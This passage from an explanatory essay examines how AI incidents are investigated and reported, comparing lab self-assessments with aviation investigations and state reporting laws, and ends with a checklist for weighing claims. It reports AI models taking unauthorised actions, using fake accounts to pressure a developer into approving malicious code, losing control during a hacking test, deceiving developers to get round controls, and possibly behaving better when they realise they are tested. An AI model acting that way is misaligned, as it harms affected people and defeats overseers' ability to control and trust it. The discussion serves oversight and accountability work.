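To check a company's account of an incident, investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, rather than rely on the company's summary. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own work on the July attack was much more limited because OpenAI had agreed to only some of the questions.

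Companies can do some of the checking themselves, but their methods may share the fault they are looking for. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by its wider search for Claude's misconduct. No team of people could have read them all. But if Claude tends to excuse a certain kind of behaviour, it may do so both when it acts and when it reviews the records. An investigator using a different company's model would be less likely to repeat the error.

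METR stands to gain from its proposal, which would give evaluators more work and influence. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The proposal is still sound, because companies' first explanations of incidents have often needed correcting.

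A second investigation can help readers weigh a company's account of its own product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on the same events. In nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. It had used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they had realised they were being tested. With only Anthropic's report, readers might not have known that the more reassuring explanation, improved training, was in dispute.

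### What aviation does differently

Reformers often cite air accident investigations as the model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has no rules to defend. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A company therefore risks less by being frank with investigators than OpenAI did by making disclosures that California quoted against it.

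Smaller mistakes go to a separate system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration first tried to run the system itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Someone who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This changes the likelihood ratio in a useful way, because people admit much more when they lose little by it, including events that harmed nobody.

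Aviation also makes it hard for companies to stay silent about accidents. Crashes are hard to hide, and airliners must carry recorders, so everyone knows that evidence exists. The evidence of most AI incidents is on a company's own servers, in whatever form the company chose to keep. An AI equivalent would require labs to keep standard logs that an outside body could demand.

The comparison with air accident investigations is limited because they can be too slow even for aircraft, which stay in service for decades. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later from a similar cause. Indonesia published its final report on the first crash a year after it happened. A lab may replace a model several times in a year, so a thorough investigation of AI agents could finish after the system is no longer in use. A short factual report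 within days, followed by a full one, would reduce that problem.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

Two state laws require AI developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

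A legal duty to report incidents makes a company's silence easier to interpret, because silence then implies that nothing reportable happened, and the company can face a penalty if that is false. But the public learns less than officials do. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, beginning in 2027.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain thefts of model weights that lead to injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test,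 so OpenAI's lawyers could at least argue that the company did not have to report it. OpenAI could even more easily leave out most of the 80 or so losses of control it acknowledged to California's investigators.

A broader definition would catch more near misses, but it would also send the emergency office many trivial reports, and a large total would encourage alarming headlines. Aviation handles this by keeping near-miss reports confidential and counting them separately from accidents. Neither state's law creates an independent investigator who could examine a company's reports and publish a finding about the cause.

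### A checklist

These questions apply to alarming and reassuring claims alike. None of them gives a verdict alone, and each can miss something.

| Question | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the claim can an outsider check, and has anyone done so? | The party may have published only the results that favoured it |
| How likely would this party be to make the same statement if it were false? | The answer is a guess, and a lab may gain from either alarm or calm |
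| What did making the statement cost, compared with staying silent? | The news may have been about to come out anyway, and a sincere party can be wrong |
| Do its supporters have their own evidence and different interests? | Independent experts can share the same mistaken assumption |
| How mild or severe could the facts be and still fit the wording? | Honest uncertainty also produces vague wording |
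| Is the party known to hold evidence that it has not shown? | It may have a good reason to withhold it, or may have avoided looking |
| If an outside reviewer agreed, was it for the same reasons? | The reviewer may have seen only what the party provided |
| Would the reasons still hold for the next model? | A claim can be out of date before anyone has finished checking it |
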